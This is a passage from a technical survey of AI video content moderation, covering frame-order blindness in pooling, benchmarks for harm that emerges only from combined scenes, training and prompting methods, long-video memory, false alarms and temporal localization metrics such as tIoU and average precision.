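Ordinary accuracy scores may not reveal such a loss. In *Revisiting Compact Streaming Video Memory*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a test from 440 videos in which something changes, such as day turning to night during a drive. At the end of each clip, they asked about the earlier state and the current one, and gave credit only if both answers were right. Guessing among four choices for each question would get both right about 6% of the time.

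| Type of memory on LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Earlier state correct | Current state correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five most recent frames only | 23.9% | 50.5% | 4.8% |
| HERMES, fixed-size memory | 27.5% | 45.9% | 7.0% |
| ReKV, archive searched for every question | 48.4% | 33.2% | 14.8% |
| StreamLoG, compressed archive searched when needed | 47.3% | 47.5% | 22.0% |

The fixed-size memory loses much of the past. The archive preserves it, but old evidence interferes with questions about the present. Kim and colleagues' StreamLoG stores every past frame in compressed form and searches this archive only if the recent frames barely change how the model represents the question. It performs best but still fails on 78% of the pairs.

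The system that keeps only five frames is competitive on existing streaming benchmarks, which shows that those benchmarks require little memory. *An Efficient Streaming Video Understanding Framework with Agentic Control* (2026) similarly found that compressing old footage heavily while preserving recent frames worked better than no compression. A moderator tuned on such benchmarks could learn to discard the footage of the keypad at 4:00 long before the back door appears at 52:00.

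StreamLoG's rule for looking back might also work poorly for moderation, because the recent frames may seem sufficient to answer a general policy question. Kim and colleagues didn't test this.

### Why pooling can make a system order-blind

A system is order-blind if it gives the same result whatever order the frames come in. Two common designs are order-blind, and the proof takes a few lines. Let $V = (x_1, \dots, x_T)$ be a video, and let $V_\pi = (x_{\pi(1)}, \dots, x_{\pi(T)})$ contain the same frames in another order.

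A moderator that takes the maximum over all the frames computes

$$M(V) = \max_t s(x_t)$$

Reordering a list doesn't change its largest member, so $M(V_\pi) = M(V)$.

A moderator that pools features computes

$$g(V) = \Phi\big(\psi(x_1) \oplus \dots \oplus \psi(x_T)\big)$$

where $\psi$ extracts features from one frame, $\oplus$ is a symmetric pool such as a sum or a mean, and $\Phi$ is any function that turns the pooled features into a score. A symmetric pool gives the same output for any order of its inputs. $\Phi$ therefore receives the same features for both videos, and $g(V_\pi) = g(V)$.

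Suppose that $V$ is harmful and $V_\pi$ is not. For example, $V$ might show a guard locking the back door and an accomplice later unlocking it, while in $V_\pi$ the door starts unlocked and the guard then locks it. Both versions get the same score, so any threshold flags both or passes both. *The Temporal Moderation Gap* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives this argument for the moderation of generated video. The argument also applies to mean, top-k and attention pooling, provided each attention weight depends only on the frame itself.

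*ORDO* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that if two labels produce the same distribution of unordered frames, no predictor that receives only those frames can do better than always guessing the more common label. A more powerful model doesn't help in this case, because its input lacks the order of the frames.

Averaging scores over short windows captures only some information about frame order. Shuffling the frames can break up a run of high scores and change the highest three-frame average. Playing the video backwards keeps every group of three neighbouring frames together, so the highest average stays exactly the same. This method can therefore detect harm that lasts several seconds, but it can't distinguish locking from unlocking.

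Some failures to detect compositional harm have causes other than ignoring frame order. The keypad, the shift change and the open door would help a burglar in any order. Taking the maximum of separate harm scores misses the combination because none of the frames is harmful alone. A symmetric pool of features could in principle catch it, since $\Phi$ could learn to detect when all three are present, provided the averaging preserves enough information about each.

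The proof is also limited because most video-language models add position encodings, numbers that mark where each token belongs, which break the symmetry. Causal attention, which lets each token draw only on tokens that come before it, breaks it too. *Causality Matters* (Shi, Long and colleagues, 2025) compared the two effects in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Reversing only the position numbers lowered the probability of the correct answer by less than 2 points, while reversing only the frames lowered it by up to 15.5 points. In that model, information about order came mainly from the sequence in which it processed the frames.

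A checker that scores only some of the frames isn't strictly order-blind either. If it always samples the same eight positions, shuffling the video puts different frames there and may change the verdict. That change comes from scoring different frames, so it isn't evidence that the checker uses their order.

### The temporal moderation gap

Cao and colleagues looked for clips that pass a frame-by-frame check but are harmful as a whole. They used generated videos of about four seconds, or 97 frames, showing accidents, hazards and self-harm. Their checker scored eight frames from each clip with Q16, an image classifier, and blocked the clip if any frame's score exceeded a threshold. A separate video-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, received the same eight frames in order and classified the whole clip as harmful or not.

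They first tested whether shuffling a video changes a video encoder's output. X-CLIP measures how well a video matches a text, and a provider might use it to screen whole clips. On 168 real clips of everyday actions, each shuffled eight times, the average similarity was 0.2429 in the original order and 0.2430 after shuffling. The AUC, which is the chance that an ordered clip scores higher than a shuffled one, was 0.499, and 0.5 means the score can't distinguish them at all. A statistical test did detect a tiny difference, so X-CLIP isn't order-blind in the strict sense of the proof, but the difference is too small to be useful. The test covered only one encoder and ordinary actions, not harmful ones.

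Scoring all 97 frames caught 35 of the 107 generated clips that the judge had labeled harmful but the eight-frame checker had passed. Those 35 were sampling failures, which a denser sample can fix. In the other 72, every frame passed. A stronger frame checker might recover a few more. Qwen2.5-VL flagged 24% of 29 such clips when it checked single frames from them. The split between the 35 and the 72 is uncertain because it depends on a threshold set with only 30 harmless clips.

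The human study is the best evidence that the harm depends on order. The researchers showed 110 people 61 of the harmful clips and 64 harmless controls. Each participant saw the clips in only one form and rated how harmful they were from 0 to 100. A rating above 50 counted as a decision to block.

| What people saw | Harmful clips blocked | Controls blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Video in its original order | 70.6% | 5.0% |
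| Eight stills in order | 59.8% | 4.6% |
| Shuffled video | 16.0% | 4.6% |
| Reversed video | 12.9% | 5.0% |
| One frame | 9.8% | 4.6% |

Reversing a clip removes most of the apparent harm even though the movement stays smooth, so the effect isn't just a reaction to jumbled pictures. The result for eight stills is encouraging for anyone building a moderator, because it suggests that a modest number of frames can convey most of the harm if they are shown in order. But eight stills from a four-second clip are half a second apart, and the same spacing over an hour would take 7,200 frames.

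The wording of the question may have exaggerated the contrast. Participants read the same description of harm as the judge. For most clips, that harm was an unsafe action or theme that emerges only from the sequence of frames, so someone who saw a single frame had an obvious reason to answer no. The controls show that the wording didn't make people block everything, but a question such as "Should a platform remove this?" would be closer to a moderator's task.

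Finally, the researchers used the judge as an order-aware detector and measured how well it separated each harmful clip from a shuffled copy of the same clip. It reached an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.50 for checking frames separately and 0.84 for the human ratings. This evaluation is partly circular because the same model had labelled the clips harmful. It is also weak evidence about ordinary moderation, which has to separate harmful clips from normal harmless videos rather than from shuffled copies. Cao and colleagues didn't measure how many harmless videos the detector would flag in use. The judge still labelled 54% of the shuffled clips harmful, while a majority of people did so for only 11%, so it was much less sensitive to the loss of order than people were.

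### Whether current models use frame order

A moderator built on a video-language model receives frames in order but may not use that order. Researchers usually test this by shuffling the frames and checking whether accuracy falls. The results depend heavily on the questions. *What Happens When* (2025) reports that strong models still did well on common video benchmarks after shuffling. In *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026), Qwen3-VL's score on one set of emotional clips rose slightly after shuffling, from 0.551 to 0.554, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell only a little. Models trained only on video lost far more on the same task, which suggests that the language-based models weren't using information in the frame order.

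Recent open models clearly use frame order on questions written to require it. Luan and colleagues measured the following accuracies on two benchmarks of such questions, without retraining the models.

| Model and benchmark | Original order | Shuffled | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, TOMATO | 32.1% | 23.3% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, TVBench | 56.1% | 37.6% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, TOMATO | 33.6% | 24.9% | 24.6% |
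| Qwen3-VL-8B, TVBench | 53.9% | 41.2% | 31.9% |

These models can use the order of frames, but they do it poorly. On TOMATO, they answer only about a third of the questions correctly, even with the frames in the right order. Part of the problem arises late in the model. A simple classifier that Luan and colleagues trained on Qwen3.5-9B's middle layers could tell speeding up from slowing down 84% of the time, but the model itself chose correctly between the two only 52% of the time.

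Training can improve a model's use of frame order. Luan and colleagues made 4,000 synthetic clips in which the unordered frames revealed little or nothing about the answer. Training on them raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on TOMATO by 21.7 points and its average over four motion benchmarks by 7.6 points. The same training with shuffled frames raised the average by only 0.8 points, so most of the gain came from the order of the frames. On one of the four benchmarks, accuracy fell by 2.3 points.

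*What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (Sadhu and Cooper, 2026) seems to contradict this. It compared ordered and shuffled frames in 41 combinations of model, training method and test set, and in 38 of them the confidence interval for the difference included zero. But the intervals were typically about 10 points wide, and each video supplied at most eight frames, so the tests could easily have missed a real effect. Shuffled frames can also reveal their own order, as when a cup is whole in one and broken in another. A shuffle test therefore shows only how much a model gains from the presented order on a particular set of questions, not whether it understands time.

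None of these studies tested the newest commercial models. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 59.9% on the forwards-or-backwards task, where chance is 50% and people scored 89.2%. The order tests also mostly cover movements within short clips. The events involving the guard and the back door might be 20 minutes apart, and the model would have to remember both, know when each happened and recognize that the second undoes the first. In Kim and colleagues' test, StreamLoG answered both questions in a pair correctly 24.3% of the time when the moments they referred to were more than nine minutes apart.

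## Recognising harm that no single scene shows

A model can receive every important frame, in the right order, and still judge each scene separately. The main test of this failure is Wang and colleagues' benchmark of 9,725 short videos. The 6,742 silent videos test whether a model can combine successive scenes, and the other 2,983 test whether it can combine picture and sound.

### Building and checking the videos

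Videos of this kind are hard to collect because a search can't identify them by any single frame or phrase. Wang and colleagues therefore generated them with a chain of AI agents. The first agent plans a story whose parts look harmless but together imply a harm from one of eight categories, such as discrimination, misinformation or illegal activity. A second judges each part alone and sends back any that is unsafe. A third confirms that the whole story conveys the intended harm, and a fourth writes the instructions for a video generator. The last agent explains why each part is harmless and how the combination becomes harmful.

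The same chain produced harmless videos for comparison. For these, the planner put sensitive elements from the same categories into a safe story, and the third agent accepted only stories that were harmless as a whole. People then checked the videos and explanations and rejected 4.75% of the samples.

The researchers tested whether viewers agreed with the labels, using 144 videos and 20 participants. One group watched the whole videos, while another watched only the separate parts in shuffled order. Both groups judged whether each video contained any harmful content.

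| Videos | Judged harmful when whole | Judged harmful in parts |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes over time, harmful | 96.25% | 2.50% |
| Scenes over time, harmless | 3.13% | 2.50% |
| Picture and sound, harmful | 98.13% | 4.38% |
| Picture and sound, harmless | 5.00% | 3.75% |
| Real videos, harmful | 93.75% | 6.25% |
| Real videos, harmless | 6.25% | 5.00% |

This is good evidence that the harm lies in the combination, and that people find it easy to recognise in a short video. But participants knew from the question that harm might be present, so the result doesn't show how many ordinary viewers would notice it.

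### How much the models caught

Wang and colleagues tested 8 commercial and 30 open models, first with a general moderation prompt and then with a written policy defining the harmful categories. The table gives results for five of these models on the silent videos.

| Model | Harmful caught, no policy | Harmful caught, with policy | Harmless passed, no policy | Harmless passed, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
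| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.9% | 44.3% | 97.1% | 99.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.7% | 38.3% | 99.8% | 99.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.2% | 14.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 15.1% | 16.5% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 13.9% | 31.4% | 93.1% | 99.8% |

A separate model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged the answers and counted a harmful video as caught only if both the verdict and the reasoning were right. In practice, a flag raised for the wrong reason might still send the video to a human reviewer, so recall could be somewhat higher than these figures for a moderator that only needs to flag videos.

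Sound didn't make the task easier. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 15.9% of the harmful audio-visual videos without a policy and 36.4% with one. A larger model helped only a little. Without a policy, Qwen2.5-VL caught 8.8% at 7 billion parameters and 15.1% at 72 billion, but with a policy the smaller version did slightly better.

Generated videos might be odd in ways that confuse models, so Wang and colleagues also collected real ones from TikTok, YouTube and Instagram. This set has 128 videos with harm spread over scenes, 50 with harm spread over picture and sound, and 122 harmless videos on related topics. Without a policy, Gemini 3.1 Pro detected 32.8% of the videos with harm spread over scenes, GPT-5.4 detected 12.5% and the open model Qwen3.5-27B detected 17.2%, so the failure is not limited to generated video.

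Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, but nobody appears to have published results for them on this benchmark. The nearest evidence is from *Same Clip, Different Moment* (Vasileva, 2026), which tested six models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, as safety monitors on real dashcam and everyday clips. All six were worse than people at telling the moments just before a hazard's marked onset from those just after it. The models judged five seconds of footage at a time, with no memory of what came before, so the study doesn't show whether they can connect scenes that are minutes apart.

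### Why more frames barely helped

Wang and colleagues varied the number of evenly spaced frames given to Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-72B from 2 to 64. Accuracy rose sharply up to 8 frames. Between 8 and 64 frames, it changed by at most 1.7 points in any of the three models, and in some cases fell slightly. Raising the resolution beyond 480 lines didn't help either.

In a 12-second video with four 3-second scenes, 8 evenly spaced frames include two from each scene. Another 56 frames would mostly repeat what the model has from the first 8. The model fails to connect the scenes, and more frames of each one wouldn't help it do that.

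Eight frames sampled evenly from an hour of video are seven and a half minutes apart. The chance of catching a given 10-second scene of the shop tour is about 2%, and the chance of catching all three, if their positions are independent, is roughly 1 in 90,000. So the result can't justify sparse sampling in a long recording.

The test may also understate the value of extra frames in short clips. All three models missed most of the harm at every frame count, so they had little ability to use better evidence. A model trained to connect scenes might gain more from extra frames, but the published test covers only models without that training.

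Models can fail to combine pictures even when the pieces are close together. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) describes videos in which each frame shows only about a fifth of the scene, in thin vertical strips, with the rest black. Successive frames together reveal the whole scene. Accuracy was between 0% and 12% across several versions of the strips. The task requires assembling a picture rather than a meaning, but the results are a reason not to assume that a model combines whatever its frames contain.

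### Policies and step-by-step prompts

Giving the model a written policy is the easiest remedy, but its effect varied greatly by model and type of harm. With the policy, Gemini 3.1 Pro's recall rose from 3.9% to 54.0% on political harm but only from 48.8% to 59.9% on risky activities. This suggests that much of the gain came from telling the model what counts as harmful, rather than from making it better at connecting scenes. GPT-5.4 gained little overall, and its recall on misinformation fell from 3.3% to zero.

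The policy also helped much less on real videos. Gemini's recall on the real scene-based videos rose from 32.8% to 35.2%, a difference of three videos, and Qwen3.5-27B did slightly worse. One explanation is that the policy listed the same categories the agents had used to generate the synthetic videos, so it fitted those videos unusually well. A developer should expect a gain closer to the one on real videos until a test on the platform's own videos shows otherwise.

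Wang and colleagues also tried a three-step prompt in which the model names the parts of the video, works out how they relate, and then judges whether the whole is harmful. The prompt improved all four models, and the weaker ones gained more, but all of them remained far behind models trained for the task.

Step-by-step prompting may not help models that already reason at length before answering. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HarmVideoBench*, using multiple-choice questions about harmful videos. Five models without a built-in reasoning mode gained about 2 points each, while three models with a built-in reasoning mode lost between 0.1 and 0.3 points. The prompt is still useful for a moderation model, because it makes the model state which scenes it combined, so a reviewer can check them.

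### Training a model to connect scenes

Training had a much larger effect than prompting. Wang and colleagues started with five sizes of Qwen3.5, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, and trained each in two stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learned to reproduce the written explanations of how harmless parts combine. The second was a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO. For each video, the model writes several answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. The reward for answer $i$ is

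$$r_i = 0.5\,R_{\text{reason}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{bin}} + 0.15\,R_{\text{cat}} + 0.05\,R_{\text{format}}$$

$R_{\text{reason}}$ is another model's rating of the reasoning. $R_{\text{bin}}$ rewards a correct harmful-or-harmless verdict, $R_{\text{cat}}$ rewards identifying the right category of harm, and $R_{\text{format}}$ rewards a complete answer in the required form.

If each term runs from 0 to 1, a complete answer with the right verdict, the right category and reasoning rated 0.8 scores 0.90. An answer with the right verdict but the wrong category and reasoning rated 0 scores 0.35. These weights discourage lucky guesses, but they also make training depend heavily on the model that rates the reasoning. If that model gave 0.8 to a persuasive argument for the wrong verdict, the answer would score 0.45, more than the right verdict with reasoning rated 0.

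Fine-tuning alone improved recall at every model size. Reinforcement learning then helped the larger models a lot but the smallest ones only a little, because the smallest models' answers scored too much alike for comparing them to provide a useful training signal. In the strongest models, the two stages together raised accuracy on harmful videos by more than 60 points while preserving accuracy on harmless ones. Recall also rose sharply on the real videos, which matters because the synthetic training and test videos came from the same chain of agents. Some of the gain may still come from learning to write explanations that the evaluator accepts, since an answer counted only if its reasoning was correct.

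In *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together*, Lv, Cui and colleagues (2026) found a similar improvement with sets of still images, such as scattered pills, an empty medicine bottle and a man lying down. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B to write three sentences before its verdict. The first names the important objects and people, the second describes the relations between them, and the third states what these imply. Recall on harmful sets rose from 45.0% to 92.0%, while the share of harmless sets that passed fell from 96.2% to 90.2%. Overall accuracy fell by 3.1 points when training left out the first sentence and by 1.0 when it left out the second. An accurate list of what is in each picture seems to matter even more than practice in spelling out the links.

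Another training method has the model check its verdict on a shorter cut of the video. *Controllable Multi-label Video Safety Detection via Adaptive Tversky Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this as part of VAD-R1, a system for reasoning about unusual events. For compositional harm, the cut would have to keep every scene that contributes to the harm. A cut showing only the back door is harmless, and a model rewarded for giving both versions the same verdict might learn to call the whole shop tour harmless too.

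### When the missing piece is outside the video

Some combinations are harmful only to a viewer who knows something that the video doesn't contain, such as what a gesture means in a particular community. HarmVideoBench tests this kind of understanding separately from others, using 1,379 harmful videos that average 92 seconds. Each video has three multiple-choice questions. The first is about evidence that a viewer can directly see or hear, the second is about a message that the viewer can work out from the video alone, and the third requires cultural, historical or social knowledge, or an understanding of likely consequences.

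| System | Visible or audible evidence | Meaning within the video | Meaning beyond the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9% | 97.5% | 96.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 84.6% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.3% | 63.7% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned | 93.5% | 83.0% | 64.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, with fetched context | 96.7% | 86.4% | 70.1% |

The middle column is closest to compositional harm, and its 84.6% is much higher than the 17.9% that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored on Wang and colleagues' silent videos. But this test is easier than moderation, because the model is given 12 frames and a transcript of a video already known to be harmful and picks the right meaning from a short list, while a moderator has to notice that the video has a harmful meaning at all.

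The method in the last row first predicts whether a question needs outside knowledge and selects the most relevant frames and stretches of transcript. If outside knowledge is needed, it fetches three short notes from a library. It also has to identify what the video shows before it draws any wider conclusion. Fine-tuning accounts for most of the improvement, raising the average over the three levels from 61.7% to 80.5%, and the full method reaches 84.4%. Removing the fetched notes lowers accuracy on the hardest questions from 70.1% to 66.8%.

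The library contains 3,316 entries drawn from the training set's explanations and annotators' notes, so it suits the test better than an open web search would. The idea is still useful for the shop tour, where the decision might depend on whether the account that posted the video belongs to the shop's owner. A moderator could look that up.

### Implicit harm in ordinary short videos

Platforms also have to deal with videos that make harmful behaviour look normal without showing a violation. For *Beyond the Explicit*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 7,110 short videos, 566 of which promote harmful values in this way. In one example, text, sound and pictures together present pregnancy as a reason to abandon a partner. The collection includes harmless videos that resemble harmful ones in theme or appearance.

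The system gives Qwen3-VL-8B 60 evenly spaced frames, a transcript and descriptions of the speaker's emotion and any background sounds. The model first names a likely category of harm, then judges the video again using detailed criteria and examples for that category. It correctly identified 73 of the 172 test videos with harmful values, compared with 27 for the plain model. It wrongly put 19 other videos in this category, only three more than the plain model. The F1 score, which combines the share of these 172 videos found with the share of flags that were correct, rose from 25.1% to 55.3%.

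F1 fell to 49.6% when the system used a single round of reasoning with the same evidence and criteria, and to 48.9% without the emotion and sound descriptions. A transcript alone may not show that a cruel scene has a cheerful tone. Even the full system missed 99 of the 172 videos, and in some of those the harm may be in one caption rather than spread across scenes.

Jokes show the same gap between open and hidden harm. In *Harm or Humor*, Sharshar, Elgendy and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.2 recognised 88.5% of openly harmful English memes but only 49.7% of those whose harm a viewer has to infer. Their collection also has 1,202 videos, which average 14 seconds. They define safe humour as free of sensitive themes, so a model could do well on the safe items by recognising themes without understanding the jokes.

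### Connecting scenes across an hour

Nobody appears to have published a test for harm that emerges only when scenes many minutes apart are considered together. *THVL-Bench*, a dataset of fewer than 1,000 items, is tagged "long-video" and "content-moderation", but its public card reports no results and doesn't mention harm spread across scenes. Developers therefore have to borrow methods from general question answering about long videos.

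The simplest method is to write notes on each segment and have a language model read them all together. *VideoLucy* (2025) describes a system that, for long videos, writes one coarse note for every 100 or 200 seconds, picks the three periods most relevant to the question, and then writes finer notes on 10-second stretches. At one note per 100 seconds, the shop tour gets 36 notes, and the keypad appears in only 10 seconds of the footage that one of them covers. That note will probably leave the keypad out, because it summarises what mostly happens in those 100 seconds.

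The table shows notes that would lose the connection next to notes that would preserve it. The last row is for the version in which a security consultant returns to the door.

| Time | Typical summary | Note that keeps the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 4:00 | The visitor enters the shop. | Alarm keypad on the wall by the staff entrance. The camera stays on it for 10 seconds. Nobody speaks. |
| 31:00 | Two employees talk near the counter. | One guard takes over from another. A clock on the wall shows the time. |
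| 52:00 | The tour continues in the stockroom. | Back door of the stockroom, unlocked. Nobody is nearby. |
| 55:00 | The visitor returns to the stockroom. | The visitor locks the same back door and says that leaving it open was a mistake. |

The useful notes record objects, their condition, where they are and what people say. They also identify the door at 55:00 as the one from 52:00. Otherwise, the later note couldn't correct the earlier one. The notes include no judgement about whether anything is suspicious. An instruction to record only suspicious events would discard the first three scenes, since each is harmless alone.

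If each 10-second segment gets a detailed note of 80 tokens, the notes for an hour of video total 28,800 tokens, about a ninth of the 252,000 that its frames use in Gemini at the default resolution. Writing the notes takes most of the computation, because a video-language model still has to process the footage closely enough to detect the keypad.

Accurate notes may not be enough, though. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) tested small versions of Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3 on tasks such as choosing a set of items that together meet several conditions. The models often failed to choose a valid set even when they had answered every question about the individual items correctly. The problem persisted when the models were given the facts as text instead of an image, and when larger versions were used. These were artificial puzzles and models of at most 12 billion parameters, so a current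 commercial model may do much better. The result is still a reason to test a note-based moderator on more than the accuracy of its notes.

A second pass can connect the notes more easily if it sorts them before comparing them. For a burglary, the groups might be protection, timing and ways in. If 12 of the 360 notes fall into these groups, they form 66 pairs and 220 triples, compared with millions of triples in the whole hour. This reduction depends on somebody having already listed the elements of that kind of harm. Sorting would not find a racist comparison between two scenes that share no obvious subject, and many of the videos in Wang and colleagues' benchmark are closer to that case than to the burglary.

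The second pass also has to look for the right evidence. *Finding the Right Evidence* (2026) reports that long-video systems often retrieve plenty of material related to a question but miss the details that would decide between the possible answers. Its method, PACE, recovered 66.9% of the cues that people had marked as important for 100 questions, compared with 56.2% for an earlier system. If a moderator had a 66.9% chance of finding each of the three shop scenes, independently, it would find all three only 30% of the time.

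For the shop tour, searching for "security" would return more keypads and cameras. A better search would target evidence that distinguishes a burglary plan from an innocent tour, such as an invitation to steal, a remark addressed to a buyer or somebody locking the door. The system could then join the three scenes and any such evidence into a clip of about a minute, and give it to a model trained on compositional harm. This would make the task much more like the existing tests, but any mistake in choosing the scenes would affect the result. Nobody appears to have measured how well the whole process works.

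### Keeping a memory while the video runs

A running memory avoids storing notes on everything, but it may discard its note about the keypad before the scene at the back door shows why the keypad matters. Keeping the original frames alongside the notes reduces the damage from a poor description, because a second pass can check whether "an employee by a wall panel" was somebody at the alarm. *Visual Agentic Memory* (2026) keeps the frames in this way and warns that a stored memory can look authoritative even when its summaries are incomplete or misleading.

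The system keeps few frames. It stored 6,876 from 105.6 hours of footage recorded over 51 days, an average of one every 55 seconds. It selects frames based on changes in the footage rather than at fixed intervals, but a keypad passed during a continuous walk might not register as a change. It scored 17.1% on the questions about that footage. On a separate benchmark of streaming video, adding the memory raised the underlying model's score only from 67.5 to 68.4.

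A memory designed for moderation could keep an index of unresolved facts, such as an unlocked door, and update each entry when the fact changes. The system could then store the keypad and the door as two short entries and discard most of the corridor footage between them. Each entry should hold both the old and the new state. If the consultant's visit overwrites "unlocked" with "locked", the moderator loses the record of the mistake that the consultant was explaining.

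### Reading guilt into innocent scenes

A system trained to find hidden connections may find them where there are none. Almost any hour filmed in a shop shows a door, a member of staff and something worth stealing, which the system could mistake for signs of a planned theft. In HarmVideoBench's sample of 200 errors from the two trained versions of Qwen3-VL-8B, unsupported leaps to a harmful conclusion made up 28% of the fine-tuned model's errors and 19.5% of those from the version that fetched context. All the benchmark's videos are harmful, so these figures don't show how often such leaps would lead a model to flag a harmless video.

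The matched harmless videos in Wang and colleagues' benchmark test the objection more directly. Most of the models tested passed more than 97% of them, but a model that rarely flags anything would do that anyway. GPT-5.4 without a policy passed them all, but its recall was only 11.2%. The trained models are better evidence. They caught far more harm without flagging noticeably more of the harmless videos, so better recall in short clips doesn't have to come from a general readiness to flag videos.

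That answer is weaker than it sounds, because the harmless videos share themes but not scenes with the harmful ones, so a model could separate the two groups by how each kind of story tends to look. A stricter test would use the same keypad, guards and door in both versions and change only the evidence that decides the case. Vasileva did something like this for road accidents by editing the responsible road user out of real footage. In five-second clips ending half a second before impact, the edit cut the models' warning rates by 16 to 62 points, but some models kept warning even when the removal was clean and people found nothing to act on.

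The choice of harmless examples also greatly changes the false-alarm rate. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 94.1% of Lv and colleagues' harmful image sets but wrongly flagged 32.7% of the harmless ones. GPT-5.4 caught 75.6% of the harmful sets and wrongly flagged only 6.3% of the harmless ones. The model that Lv and colleagues trained balanced the two rates better than either, but most of the harmful sets came from image generators. If the harmless sets contained more ordinary photographs than the harmful sets did, the model may have partly learned to recognise generated pictures.

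Length makes the problem worse because an hour-long video has many more combinations to misread. Suppose a moderator judges the 286 pairs and triples from the 12 selected notes separately, and wrongly flags 1% of harmless combinations. If the errors were independent, it would flag about 94% of harmless hour-long videos. The true figure would be lower because many combinations share scenes, but the 99% accuracy measured on single short clips still can't be used to estimate accuracy on an hour of video. Judging a few well-supported combinations is safer than flagging the video if any combination looks harmful.

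A developer can also require the moderator to name the scenes behind each flag, state what they convey or make possible together, and give the best innocent explanation for them. A reviewer can then compare the harmful and innocent readings.

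## Finding when the harm happens

A reviewer who has only a "harmful" label for an hour of video doesn't know where to look. Temporal localization means stating when something happens, as one or more time intervals. With an interval, a reviewer can go straight to the passage and check it, and a platform can cut or blur it and leave the rest up. An uploader who disagrees can contest that passage instead of guessing what the platform objected to.

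In a demonstration of *SafeLens*, the report on one short clip lists hate speech from 0:06 to 0:24 with 93% confidence and another passage from 3:06 to 3:12 with 73%. Each entry has a category and a one-sentence reason. The report also groups several events into one window from 0:42 to 2:43. That is precise enough for a reviewer, but a platform that cut the whole window might remove harmless speech along with the hate.

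### Scoring an interval

The usual measure is temporal intersection over union, or tIoU. For a predicted interval $P$ and a true interval $G$, it is

$$\mathrm{tIoU}(P, G) = \frac{|P \cap G|}{|P \cup G|}$$

Suppose a fight lasts from 600 to 640 seconds and the system reports 610 to 660. The two intervals share 30 seconds and together cover 60, so the tIoU is 0.5.

Reporting 600 to 620 or 600 to 680 would also score 0.5. Blurring the shorter interval leaves half of the fight visible, while blurring the longer one hides the whole fight and 40 harmless seconds. A platform that blurs automatically should therefore also measure what share of the harmful seconds its intervals cover, and what share of the seconds in its intervals are harmful.

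The same timing error lowers the score more when the event is short. A predicted interval of the right length can start 3.3 seconds early or late on a 10-second event and still have a tIoU of 0.5, but on a 2-second event it can be off by only 0.67 seconds. *HAPACT* (2026), a benchmark of physical impacts in films, counts a prediction as correct if its tIoU is at least 0.3, because the impacts last 0.20 seconds on average.

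Frame sampling also limits how precise an interval can be. With 256 frames sampled from an hour of video, at most one frame shows the alarm keypad in the shop tour. The system can then place the scene only somewhere between the frame before and the frame after. Reporting that 28-second stretch gives a tIoU of 0.36. A reviewer would find the interval useful, but it would count as a miss on a benchmark that requires 0.5.

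Most systems return a list of intervals ranked by confidence, and average precision at a threshold scores the whole list. As *AutoLoc* (2018) explains, a prediction is correct only if it has the right category and its tIoU with a true segment exceeds the threshold. If the video has $N$ true segments and $c_k$ is 1 when the $k$-th prediction is correct and 0 otherwise, then

$$\mathrm{AP} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_k c_k \, \frac{c_1 + \dots + c_k}{k}$$

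If a video has two fights and the system's first and third predictions are correct, the average precision is (1 + 2/3)/2, or 0.83. Mean average precision, or mAP, is the average of these scores over categories or search queries.

Frame-level average precision applies the same formula to single frames, ranked by their harm scores. Many studies also report the frame-level AUC, the chance that a harmful frame scores higher than a harmless one. The two can differ widely when harm is sparse. If the hour of street interviews is sampled at one frame per second, and 36 harmless frames score higher than all ten frames of the beating and the rest score lower, the AUC is 0.99 but the average precision is only 0.13. A high AUC is therefore weak evidence that a system can find a few seconds of harm in an hour.

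### Training on labelled segments

The most direct way to build a localizer is to train it on videos in which people have marked the harmful segments. *HateClipSeg* (Wang, Wang and Lee, 2025) provides such a dataset, made from 435 YouTube and BitChute videos, each 3 to 10 minutes long. Software cut the videos into 11,714 segments averaging 8.84 seconds, using sentence boundaries in the speech and scene changes in long silences. Annotators then marked segments as offensive if they contained hateful, insulting, sexual, violent or self-harm content.

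The annotators worked in pairs, labelling each video separately, discussing their disagreements and then relabelling the disputed parts. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, reached 0.817 on whether a whole video was offensive and 0.757 on individual segments. Even after discussion, people agreed less about where the offence was than about whether there was any, and some of a model's apparent errors may reflect this disagreement.

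The dataset supports three tasks. In the first, a model classifies a pre-cut segment as offensive or normal from one frame and the transcript. One model reached a macro-F1 of 69.5%, which is the average of its F1 scores for the two classes. In the second, a model judges each moment of a stream without seeing later footage, and one scored 62.8%. In the third, localization, the system has to find the segments itself.

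For localization, the researchers trained ActionFormer, a detector originally built to find human actions. It works in four steps:

1. An encoder turns the video into features, here four sets per second.
2. The detector combines each moment's features with those of its neighbours, over both short and long stretches.
3. For each moment, it predicts whether something offensive is happening and how far away the start and end are.
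4. It ranks the resulting intervals by confidence and removes near-duplicates.

The table shows results for the version that used only pictures.

| tIoU required | Offensive segments found | Predictions that were correct | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 84.7% | 45.7% | 59.4% |
| 0.5 | 75.1% | 40.5% | 52.7% |
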